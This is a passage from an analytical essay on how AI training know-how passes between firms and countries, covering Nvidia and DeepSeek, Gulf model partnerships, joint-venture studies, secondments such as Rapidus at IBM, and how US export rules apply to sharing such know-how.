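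Hygon kept growing after it lost the support. Its revenue rose from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 2.31 billion in 2021, when it made its first profit, helped by sales of a new accelerator chip for deep learning. But it also spent 3.54 billion yuan (more than $500 million) on research and development over those three years, well above AMD's licence fee. The licence gave Hygon a working product to start from, but the company then had to pay for a lot of practice.

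Hygon has kept improving its processors since then, if an unofficial roadmap is accurate. Its 64-core chip did about 15 per cent more work per clock cycle than the first generation, and a planned 128-core chip would add another 17 per cent. That would roughly match AMD's Zen 3, two generations after the design that AMD licensed. According to Heise online's *Hygon C86-5G*, the current processors are probably still based on Zen. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker readies 128-core, 512-thread CPU with AVX-512 and 16-channel DDR5-5600 support* reports that the roadmap describes everything since the 64-core chip as a new design of Hygon's own. Either way, Hygon has improved on the licensed generation without AMD's help, though AMD was by then selling Zen 5 chips with up to 192 cores.

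A licence for one version of a training system would probably become outdated faster than one for a processor design, because training methods improve quickly. The terms to examine in an AI deal are therefore those that help the recipient improve on the licensed version, by permitting modifications and providing enough contact with the original engineers to understand the system.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

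The help Nvidia allegedly gave DeepSeek resembles a support duty without a joint venture. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026. The committee had obtained records from Nvidia covering the company's activities in 2024, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Moolenaar quotes only a few phrases from those records. He writes that Nvidia's "technology development personnel" helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia noted in an internal report that DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours to train. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek's model to business customers as a ready-made package, and used DeepSeek's R1 to write low-level code for its own chips. Nvidia told the committee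 that the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its products.

Only the first two of these concern training. Packaging a finished model helps to distribute it, and Nvidia's use of R1 to write code benefited Nvidia.

The two phrases about training are also weaker evidence than they look. Both the figure of 2.788 million hours and the phrase about optimised co-design appear in DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, where DeepSeek's engineers use the latter to describe their own work. An Nvidia employee who had only read the report could have copied both into a summary for colleagues. If Nvidia's record is older than the report, the shared wording would instead suggest close contact between the companies, but Moolenaar does not say when the record was written.

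Moolenaar's statement that Nvidia's staff took part presumably rests on parts of the records that the letter does not quote. It is plausible, since chip makers often help large customers with the sort of low-level tuning that DeepSeek did. Moolenaar calls the help "extensive" but also writes that Nvidia thought DeepSeek deserved "standard technical support". These descriptions leave the amount of help unclear, and it could have been anything from a few answered emails to six months of joint engineering.

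Moolenaar goes further and argues that Nvidia's support enabled DeepSeek to reach the frontier. The GPU hours are not evidence of this, because they measure how much compute the whole run used, not how much Nvidia's help saved. Nobody has measured what DeepSeek would have achieved unaided. If utilisation had been 30 per cent without the help, instead of about 35, pretraining would have needed 17 per cent more chip-hours, but at 34 per cent it would have needed only 3 per cent more. Moolenaar quotes nothing that favours one figure over the other. To find out how much the help mattered, someone would have to compare the speed of DeepSeek's code before and after Nvidia's engineers suggested changes, and ask whether DeepSeek's own staff were already working on the same problems.

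Nvidia replied publicly that China has plenty of domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, The Standard reported. The company neither confirmed nor denied that its engineers had helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objects that DeepSeek's models reached the Chinese military after Nvidia had supported the company, which Nvidia had no public reason to expect. He does not allege that the support broke export rules, and he acknowledges that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" at the time and appeared to be a civilian research laboratory. Nvidia had sold the H800 in China before the United States restricted the chip in 2023.

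Moolenaar recommended clearer guidance on the H200 rule, to keep military users from gaining access to the chips through ostensibly civilian buyers, and restrictions on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. Neither recommendation covers technical support. Even if the Commerce Department adopted both, Nvidia's engineers could give the same help to another Chinese laboratory that is not on any list, provided they did not reveal technology that the EAR controls. H200 sales may well make such help more common, since customers usually expect support with expensive hardware.

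### Building models in the Gulf

Some partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, involving organisations that were not on the Entity List, openly aimed to build a language model. The partners published papers that show roughly who did what.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, developed its early Falcon models with the Paris start-up LightOn. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how they filtered web pages and removed duplicates to produce about 5 trillion tokens of training text. The paper had authors from both organisations, but the first and last, Guilherme Penedo and Julien Launay, both listed LightOn as their affiliation, so LightOn's researchers were central to the data work, which may be the most valuable part of pretraining know-how. TII provided its own researchers and computing power rented from Amazon.

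Several of the LightOn researchers moved to other companies, and TII went on to release new generations of Falcon. This is what one would expect if TII's staff had learned from the partnership, but it doesn't prove that they did, because TII was also hiring experienced people from elsewhere and could read published research.

In the second case, the hardware stayed in the United States. Cerebras, a Californian chip company, built and operated a supercomputer called Condor Galaxy 1 in Santa Clara for G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. In 2023 Cerebras, G42's subsidiary Inception and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used it to train Jais, a model with 13 billion parameters that works in Arabic and English. The team had only 72 billion tokens of Arabic, compared with 279 billion of English and computer code, so it went through the Arabic text 1.6 times. Deciding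 how many times to repeat scarce text in one language is the kind of skill that a partner can reuse on any hardware.

G42's side probably gained less reusable knowledge about running clusters. Cerebras's own staff ran the machine, and its very large chips spare engineers much of the work of splitting a model into pieces. An engineer who had trained Jais on that machine would still have had to learn how to split a model before training a large one on thousands of Nvidia chips.

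### What economists have measured

The Gulf cases are too few to show how much partners usually learn. Economists have far more data on ordinary industries in China, where the government long required foreign companies in many sectors to form joint ventures with local ones.

The study closest to a test of know-how transfer is *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025), which covers carmaking in China. Foreign carmakers could own at most half of a joint venture, and the Chinese partner often made cars under its own brand as well. Bai, Barwick and colleagues examined whether the partner's own cars came to share the strengths of the foreign brand's. For example, BMW's venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW made cars that used little fuel. If knowledge passed through the ventures, Brilliance's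 own cars should have had better engines than other Chinese cars, and FAW's should have used less fuel.

In their 2023 working paper, Bai and colleagues used ratings and breakdown rates from the market-research firm J.D. Power for nearly all car models made in China between 2001 and 2014. Their sample covered 23 joint ventures, 12 Chinese carmakers that were partners in them and 7 that were not. They compared strengths and weaknesses within each model, so a partner that was good at everything would not distort the result. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, its Chinese partner's own cars in the same class scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on that aspect than other Chinese cars.

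The effect was small. In the final version, Bai and colleagues attribute 8.3 per cent of the partners' quality improvement over the period to ties with the ventures, compared with Chinese carmakers without such ties. The partners would apparently have made most of their progress without those ties. The breakdown rate of Chinese-branded cars fell by more than 75 per cent during those years, and carmakers without a foreign partner, such as BYD, could also learn from competitors and suppliers.

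Bai and colleagues also investigated how the knowledge moved. Using LinkedIn profiles, they found that people changed jobs more often between a venture and its own Chinese partner than between unconnected firms. These extra moves could explain up to 54 per cent of the effect, and the effect was stronger when more of the people moving were engineers and designers. Shared parts suppliers could explain up to 65 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the explanations overlap. Formal transfers hardly mattered, as only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture.

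Jiang and colleagues studied manufacturing as a whole, matching government records of joint ventures to data on Chinese firms and their patents from 1998 to 2007. They compared firms that became joint-venture partners, before and after the change, with firms that never did. Becoming a partner raised a firm's productivity by about 7.3 per cent and its patent applications by about 5 per cent. The productivity gain was 15 per cent under a different statistical method that allows effects to vary between firms and over time. The estimates were larger when the foreign investor was American or British, though the American estimate is imprecise.

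Some knowledge also spread beyond the partners. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, each extra percentage point in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales was associated with about 0.9 per cent higher productivity among the industry's other Chinese firms. Afterwards the figure was nearly 1.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues think foreign companies brought better technology once they trusted the rules more.

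How much firms learned from becoming partners depended on their age and ownership. Young firms gained about 14 per cent in productivity, older ones gained almost nothing, and state ownership also reduced the benefit. Rich and experienced companies can fail to learn too. Bai and colleagues point out that General Motors, which ran a factory in the United States with Toyota from 1984, tried for more than two decades to spread Toyota's production methods to its other American plants, with little success.

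### From cars to language models

The finding about job moves probably applies to AI, because so much training know-how is tacit. If more of it moves with engineers than through patents or licences, a government that reviews only the licence in an AI venture will miss much of what passes between the partners. Shared suppliers may also spread know-how in AI, as they did in the car industry. A parts maker that had learned to meet a foreign carmaker's standards could supply better parts to the carmaker's Chinese partner. Similarly, a chip company that has solved a problem for one AI developer can recognise it quickly at another. Nvidia would then spread know-how even without intending to pass on anyone's secrets.

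Percentages such as a 7.3 per cent rise in a factory's productivity cannot be converted into chips or months of AI progress. Both studies also measure what reached the Chinese partner's other business, while an export-control official would care about the capability inside the joint venture too. Most of the foreign carmakers had to accept a partner to enter the market, whereas an AI developer that chooses to form a venture can refuse to share its best methods, or can decide that the money justifies sharing them.

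AI ventures also differ from car ventures in how quickly know-how becomes outdated and how quickly it can be transferred. The car study covers 13 years, but a training method that took even three years to leak would often be out of date by then. However, an AI developer can hand over a finished model, and the data and code behind it, in an afternoon, while a carmaker can't pass on the ability to build a good engine by copying a file. Leakage from an AI venture could therefore be much smaller than in cars if the partners share only general advice, and much larger if they share a repository.

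Success stories also call for caution, because stronger firms are more likely to be chosen as partners. Jiang and colleagues found that foreign investors tended to choose Chinese partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative than average, so a simple comparison with other firms would have exaggerated what the partners learned. The argument about DeepSeek has the same problem. Nvidia has most to gain from helping the laboratories that already use its chips well, and those laboratories would probably train good models even without its engineers. Jiang and colleagues could correct for this selection with data on more than 115,000 firms that never became partners, but there is no similar group of laboratories to compare with DeepSeek.

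## What do secondments pass on that documents do not?

In the Chinese car industry, engineers who changed jobs seem to have carried much more knowledge between partners than patents did. In a secondment, staff make this kind of move under a contract, usually for some months or years. Who learns depends on who travels and who does the work.

### Three kinds of posting

The American developer could send an expert to the foreign telecommunications group's data centre to teach the group to run large training jobs by itself. The group's engineers would first watch how the expert deals with a slow run, including which measurements the expert checks and which they ignore. The engineers would then run the next job themselves, while the expert watches and stops them from restarting anything that would recover on its own. Because they practise on their own chips and network, they can use what they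 learn straight away. But they learn only what one person knows, and an expert in a hurry may fix every problem alone, leaving the group with a fast system that nobody on its staff can repair.

Alternatively, the developer could bring a trainee from the group to California. The trainee would see much more of the operation, including arguments over data mixtures and runs that the team gives up on, and several experienced people could correct the trainee's mistakes. The length of the stay matters a great deal, because the problems that need the most judgement are rare. If one came up every nine days, a trainee would see one or two in a two-week visit and about 40 in a year. Back home, the trainee would have to make the methods work on different equipment and teach colleagues who saw none of it.

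The partners could also put a mixed team in a third location, such as a data centre in Abu Dhabi that neither of them owns. If the group's engineers take every second night shift, they have to decide for themselves whether to restart a run, and the developer's engineers can tell them in the morning what they got wrong. If they only look after storage and cooling, they could spend a year at the site without learning to train a model. The developer's staff may also learn something, for instance about text in the group's language.

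All of these postings work better if the recipient is already fairly skilled. If an expert sees a jump in the loss and leaves it alone, a beginner won't recognize that as a decision, but an engineer who has trained smaller models knows what else the expert could have done and can ask why they didn't. Correction also helps most when the learner's attempt was nearly right.

### Copying a laser

The classic evidence that people learn some skills only through personal contact comes from a study of laser building. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which no other team had managed. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building one reached Britain. He conducted interviews at seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and at the North American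 laboratories they had learned from.

Someone who had built the simplest version of the laser before could build another in a few days. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one using written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The British laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and people who moved between laboratories. In four of the 12 transfers that Collins mapped, somebody spent a longer period at the laboratory that already had the skill, for example on a visiting fellowship or a student placement. These stays are the study's closest equivalent to secondments.

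Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which keeps information from a visitor who doesn't know what to ask.

Scientists also left things out because they did not realise those things mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A large capacitor had to sit close to the laser's top electrode, because the laser would not work with a long connecting lead. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor at that height, while someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench.

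Contact can also pass on mistakes. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One team found such electrodes impossible to make. A second team filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks the British teams could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

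The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. The teachers needed expertise too. Every laboratory that taught others had built a working laser itself, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built one. Similarly, a manager who has only read the logs of a training run would probably be a poor substitute for the engineer who ran it.

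Documents may be more useful in AI than they were for lasers. Training code is closer to a working laser than to a circuit diagram, since a recipient with the same hardware can run it. Collins also thought the TEA laser was unusually well suited to showing tacit knowledge, because it was new and experimental. Even so, a British laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians, so strong teams could build one largely by themselves. Later articles gave more detail, down to manufacturers' part numbers, but an American team following one of them still began by phoning its authors.

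### Designing a bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if their designers stopped work and trained no successors. Even with the documents, they argued, a later team would have to reinvent part of what the designers had known. They based this argument on the history of nuclear weapons and the designers' recollections.

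The physicists of the Manhattan Project badly misjudged the task, according to an article in The Independent. They thought the hard part was producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the weapon would not be challenging enough. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

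An American experiment in the 1960s suggests, however, that documents can pass on a lot. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to build it, though, so their success is compatible with much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Able people can do much of the design work from documents, but they need more help from experienced people to build something that works. The same is probably true of language models, whose designs are much easier to find in published papers than advice on keeping a large cluster running.

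### Rapidus in Albany

IBM willingly taught chipmaking skills to engineers from Rapidus, a company that Japanese firms founded in 2022 with government support. In 2021 IBM had announced the first chip of the 2-nanometre generation, which has very small transistors, and Rapidus wants to mass-produce such chips in Chitose, in northern Japan. Under a December 2022 agreement, its engineers joined IBM's researchers at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, according to IBM's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan*. They were hosted trainees, but they also helped develop the technology. Because they were foreign nationals in the United States, deemed-export rules could apply before any technology left the country.

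Rapidus sent seven engineers to IBM's laboratory in April 2023 and planned to increase the number to 200, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung, Step Aside"... 100 Nippon Rapids Employees Dispatched to IBM Lab*. About half worked on production processes. They could practise on an experimental production line, where the laboratory looks for the causes of faulty chips, such as contamination. The Government of Japan (2024) put the number at around 100 by March 2024, and Tom's Hardware puts the total for 2023 and 2024 at more than 150. In June 2024 Rapidus and IBM extended the work to packaging (joining several small chips into one product), and IBM (2024) promised that engineers from both companies would work on it together.

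The early results were good. Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and announced in July that it had begun making prototypes. TrendForce (2025) reports that the transistors were the same type IBM had made. Rapidus had never made a chip before, but it had this type of transistor working in Japan 27 months after sending its first engineers to Albany.

Progress since then seems to have been slower. Turning working transistors into working memory has proved considerably harder, according to *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026). SRAM is the fast memory built into a processor, and an advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. People familiar with the project said in November 2026 that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM and was at least months behind schedule (Eastmoney, *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破*, 2026).

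Rapidus replied that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028, and that details of its research were confidential (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). On 3 December, Nikkei Asia reported that only Rapidus's standard chips would be ready by then. The more powerful chips for AI data centres would not be ready until fiscal 2028 or later, which a company executive attributed to growing demands from customers (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026).

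The delay does not mean that the secondments failed. IBM's researchers could teach Rapidus how to make a 2-nanometre transistor, but they had never mass-produced one, because IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015. We also cannot know how far Rapidus would have got without IBM.

For AI, the case suggests that a recipient can still face years of work even with a willing teacher, 150 trainees and more than 2 trillion yen (about $13 billion) of public money. However, AI engineers may learn faster, because they can often test a change to their training code in hours, while a silicon wafer takes weeks to go through a factory.

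### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge

People often cite Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, as proof of how much one employee can carry away. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German venture that used centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. Khan was an ordinary FDO employee, not a secondee. The closest he came to a secondment was about two weeks at Urenco's Almelo site in 1974, where he translated German documents about a newer centrifuge.

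Khan went back to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon took charge of its enrichment project. He had copied centrifuge designs and information about parts suppliers. A courier could have carried these papers, but Khan had spent more than three years around centrifuge engineers, so he could also read the drawings and knew whom to approach for materials. Because he brought both the papers and the skill, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

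Neither was enough by itself. Khan had never run an enrichment plant, and Pakistan needed a large team of its own engineers, much foreign equipment and several more years before it could make weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s. His network later sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, which had not built a working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Libya may have lacked commitment as well as experienced engineers, but its failure fits Collins's finding that recipients need some ability of their own.

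A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because prosecutors had not served the summons properly, so no court ever settled the case on its merits.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers learned

In AI, the most detailed evidence about people's movements covers whole careers. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, looked up the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a catalogue that draws on the affiliations researchers give in their publications, and found recorded affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, while 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just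 one year.

An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two more papers and raised the number of researchers to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had purely Chinese careers, nearly the same share as before, and 80 had an American affiliation. Most of those 80 are now in China, and the update describes them as carrying methods from the American research system.

Affiliations are poor evidence of what these people learned. A year in the United States could have been a degree course, a job or a visit from which the researcher always meant to return. Only the last resembles a secondment, and none of the published figures identifies secondments. The high rate of return is also partly a result of the sample, since people who wrote papers for a Chinese company are more likely than other Chinese researchers to live in China.

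OpenAlex also seems to have mixed up people with the same name. The American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's list include a children's hospital, the copyright organisation Creative Commons and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. They place DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but he is usually described as having studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. Such errors add foreign affiliations that people never had, so the true share of DeepSeek's researchers with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than reported.

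Another entry may be wrong in a different way. Zegart and Johnston record Daya Guo, a leading contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom. But according to Tech Buzz China (2026), Guo did a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University, jointly supervised by Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, and interned at that laboratory.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Since Microsoft opened the laboratory in 1998, Chinese researchers have been able to learn from an American company without leaving the country. Microsoft's job advertisement *Talent Program Project Management Intern* lists internships, visiting scholarships and joint laboratories with universities among the laboratory's programmes. In another notice, Microsoft asks for Chinese citizens who can work full-time for 6 to 12 months. An intern who remains enrolled at a university and returns there afterwards is much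 like a hosted trainee, although the university does not usually employ the intern.

Wang (2016) reported that more than 500 of the laboratory's former staff and students were working at large Chinese technology firms by 2016. Among the Chinese AI researchers that Tech Buzz China tracks, the laboratory is still the most common link to a foreign organisation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* argues that Microsoft trained a generation of Chinese experts and strengthened China's military and surveillance state.

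The number of alumni is good evidence that the laboratory taught many people to do research, but weaker evidence that it passed on the know-how for training today's large models. Guo worked there on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which process computer code and are tiny compared with DeepSeek-V3. That experience would have helped with DeepSeek's later models for programming, but it would not have taught anyone to divide a training run across 2,000 chips.

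Some of the people involved came from restricted parties. ChinAI's *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities* reports that the laboratory stopped taking students from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities closely tied to military research. Asia Times reports that Yu Wu, a core contributor to R1, earned a doctorate at Beihang University under a Microsoft Research Asia scientist. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

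The laboratory's researchers also wrote at least three papers in about a year with scholars from the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology, according to a 2019 Agence France-Presse article in the South China Morning Post. The US government had put the university on the Entity List in 2015. Microsoft said that the research complied with American and local laws and that it published the work so everyone could benefit. The article describes joint research but doesn't mention secondments in either direction.

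Other moves were ordinary hiring. Tian Qi, a former Microsoft technologist, became chief scientist of an AI unit at Huawei, which is on the Entity List (The Washington Times (2025)). In 2023 Microsoft was also planning to move 20 to 40 of the laboratory's researchers in the other direction, to Vancouver, according to a Financial Times report that 赵 summarises in *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*.

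### Engineers with suitcases

In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that the drives held 80 terabytes of training data and that the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

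The engineers were on a business trip to use hardware. They already knew how to train a model, and there is no sign that the data centre's staff taught them anything or learned anything from them. If each server held eight chips as powerful as the H200, the company was renting about 2,400 chips, roughly three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The same arrangement could therefore need a licence today because of the chips, not because of what the engineers knew.

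There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI company seconding a training engineer to a restricted party. DeepSeek was not on any US list when Nvidia allegedly helped it, and the phrases Moolenaar quotes do not show that an Nvidia engineer worked inside DeepSeek. Microsoft's students from listed universities come closest, but they went to Microsoft to learn, and Microsoft did not send staff to the universities. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such secondments do not happen, because employers arrange them privately and have little reason to announce them.

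## When does sharing training know-how need a US export licence?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have no separate rules for secondments or joint ventures. If an engineer from an American developer teaches a foreign partner to train models, whether the developer needs a licence depends on what the engineer reveals, who learns it and what they will use it for. A company can work through five questions in order:

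1. Is the information "technology", or source code, that the EAR cover?
2. Is it already published, or does it come from fundamental research?
3. Does the control list name it, and for which countries?
4. Does the exchange count as an export or a release, and to which country?
5. Do the recipient, the end use or an American's support require a licence anyway?

Most training know-how is not on the control list, so whether sharing it needs a licence usually depends on who receives it and what they will use it for. One of the rules also applies to Americans even when the information is outside the EAR, so a company that finds it doesn't need a licence under one rule still has to check the others.

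### Is it technology, and is it already public?

"Technology" in the EAR means information, spoken or written, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the item can be software. A data recipe or a set of training settings is therefore probably technology, because a team needs it to develop a particular model. An engineer's judgement that a jump in the loss will settle by itself is harder to classify. It may save the team a day's work, but the team could finish the model without it. BIS does not appear to have published an opinion on whether such judgements are technology.

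The EAR cover all technology in the United States and American technology anywhere else. They still apply if an engineer who learned a secret method at a Californian company explains it to someone in Singapore.

Published information is outside the EAR, even if it goes to a company on the Entity List. Information counts as published once the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for instance through a paper or an open website. DeepSeek has published its learning-rate schedule but not the schedules its engineers tried and rejected.

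Fundamental research is also outside the export rules. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published, by researchers who have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. A university group that has invented a better way to balance the load between experts in a mixture-of-experts model can discuss it with Chinese visitors before the paper comes out, as long as it intends to publish. A company's researchers can qualify too, but not for methods the company plans to keep secret. The details that Anthropic cut from METR's report to avoid helping other developers would be an example.

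### Why the control list mostly leaves it out

Each entry on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control, which determine which countries an exporter needs a licence for. Anything that the EAR cover but no entry describes is classified as EAR99. A company can usually send EAR99 technology to China without a licence unless the recipient or the use is restricted.

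The list mainly controls know-how through its connection to a listed product. For example, it controls the technology required to develop or produce advanced AI chips, and the technology required to develop, produce or use servers that contain them. "Required" covers only the technology that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) contrasts it with the broader word "necessary" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. Information about how to design a chip's memory connections could meet the narrower test, but a data recipe could not, because it doesn't affect the chip's speed.

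Advice on running the chips comes closer to needing a licence. But the EAR defines "use" as six activities together: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has long taken this to mean that information about only one of them is not "use" technology, unless the relevant control-list entry names that activity separately. An engineer who explains how many of a chip's processing units to reserve for communication is explaining only how to operate it, so the advice is probably EAR99. That could change if the explanation revealed unpublished details of the chip's design. Support from a chip maker such as Nvidia therefore carries more legal risk than support from a model developer, because Nvidia's engineers know such details and most developers' engineers don't.

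BIS could write an entry for training methods, but it would be hard to draft. Nobody has a measure of when skill in mixing data becomes sensitive, as there is for a chip's speed. An entry broad enough to cover most useful methods would also cover much of what engineers discuss at conferences, and the published part would be exempt. A narrow entry for one secret technique would reveal to competitors that the technique existed and was worth having.

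### The entry for model weights

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries, and it exempted weights that anyone could download. The entry did not cover the data recipe, the training code or the engineers' experience. If it had taken effect, a developer would have needed a licence to send a finished frontier model to a joint venture in Shanghai, but could still have taught the venture's staff to train one.

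Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations, which confused people. In November 2025 the law firm ArentFox Schiff complained that the rule might remain in the text of the EAR. In June 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described 4E091 as an existing requirement that BIS was not enforcing. BIS removed the entry in the November 2026 rule.

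By then, the threshold was too high to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models. As methods improve, a growing number of capable models will fall below any threshold based on computing power, unless BIS keeps lowering it.

### Release, and the engineer who stays in California

Emailing a file to Shanghai is an export in the ordinary sense, but a release can also happen without a file. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a copy of the regulation from February 2026, covers conversations in the United States or abroad. A video call can therefore be a release, and so can a data centre tour if the visitor learns something controlled.

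The same section requires permission for any act that causes a release through "access information", such as a password, if exporting the technology itself would need a licence. If partners share a repository that contains controlled source code, an administrator who gives a foreign engineer the password may cause a release without discussing the code. Merely having the password is not a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count because it reveals nothing, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. A company that relies on this distinction will need records of which files the engineer opened.

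A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. Under the deemed export rule, the destination is the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". If an engineer was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, a release to that engineer in California is a deemed export to Canada. The rule does not apply to American citizens or holders of green cards (US permanent residence permits), because they are not foreign persons.

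The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines releasing source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export", but excludes object code, the compiled form that a computer runs and people can't easily read. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese trainee run a compiled training program without making a deemed export. Letting the trainee read the program's source code would be a deemed export, but it would need a licence only if the code were controlled for China.

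### Recipients and uses that change the answer

EAR99 technology generally needs a licence if it goes to a company on the Entity List, because most listings cover everything subject to the EAR. Training settings that a developer could send freely to an unlisted laboratory in Shanghai would therefore need a licence if sent to Zhipu, which is listed. This makes the list the strongest US control on ordinary training know-how, but its effect depends on BIS keeping it up to date. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, cited by S&P Global (2026).

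The list is easiest to get around through joint ventures. The suspended Affiliates Rule would count the stakes of listed owners "individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If two listed companies owned 30 and 20 per cent of a Shanghai venture and an American developer owned the rest, the rule would restrict the venture because the listed companies' combined stake would be 50 per cent, even though neither had a majority. Kharon, a company that sells data on restricted parties, explains that the calculation starts again at each level of ownership. If the venture owned half of a data-centre company, the rule would restrict that company too, although the listed companies would together hold only a 25 per cent interest in it.

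The rule would be based on ownership, not control. A listed partner with 40 per cent could appoint the venture's chief engineer without triggering it, though BIS would treat the stake as a red flag that the exporter has to investigate. If the exporter knew that a listed party owned part of the venture but could not establish how much, it would need a licence to proceed.

None of this will be in force before 10 January 2027, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspension is due to end. US officials have linked the suspension to trade negotiations with China, so what happens next may depend more on those talks than on joint ventures. Until then, a venture generally escapes its listed partner's restrictions, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains. But Kharon reports that BIS has warned that an exporter would probably break the rules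 by dealing with an affiliate that acts as an agent or shell for a listed firm. If the developer knows that the venture will pass its settings to the listed partner, the partner is the real recipient and the developer needs a licence.

End-use rules can apply even if nobody involved is on a list. One covers anything subject to the EAR that the exporter knows is for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. A separate rule covers ordinary military users, but for China it applies only to certain listed items, which don't include EAR99 training know-how. A developer that taught a Chinese army unit to train a logistics model would have to check whether the unit did intelligence work or was on the Entity List.

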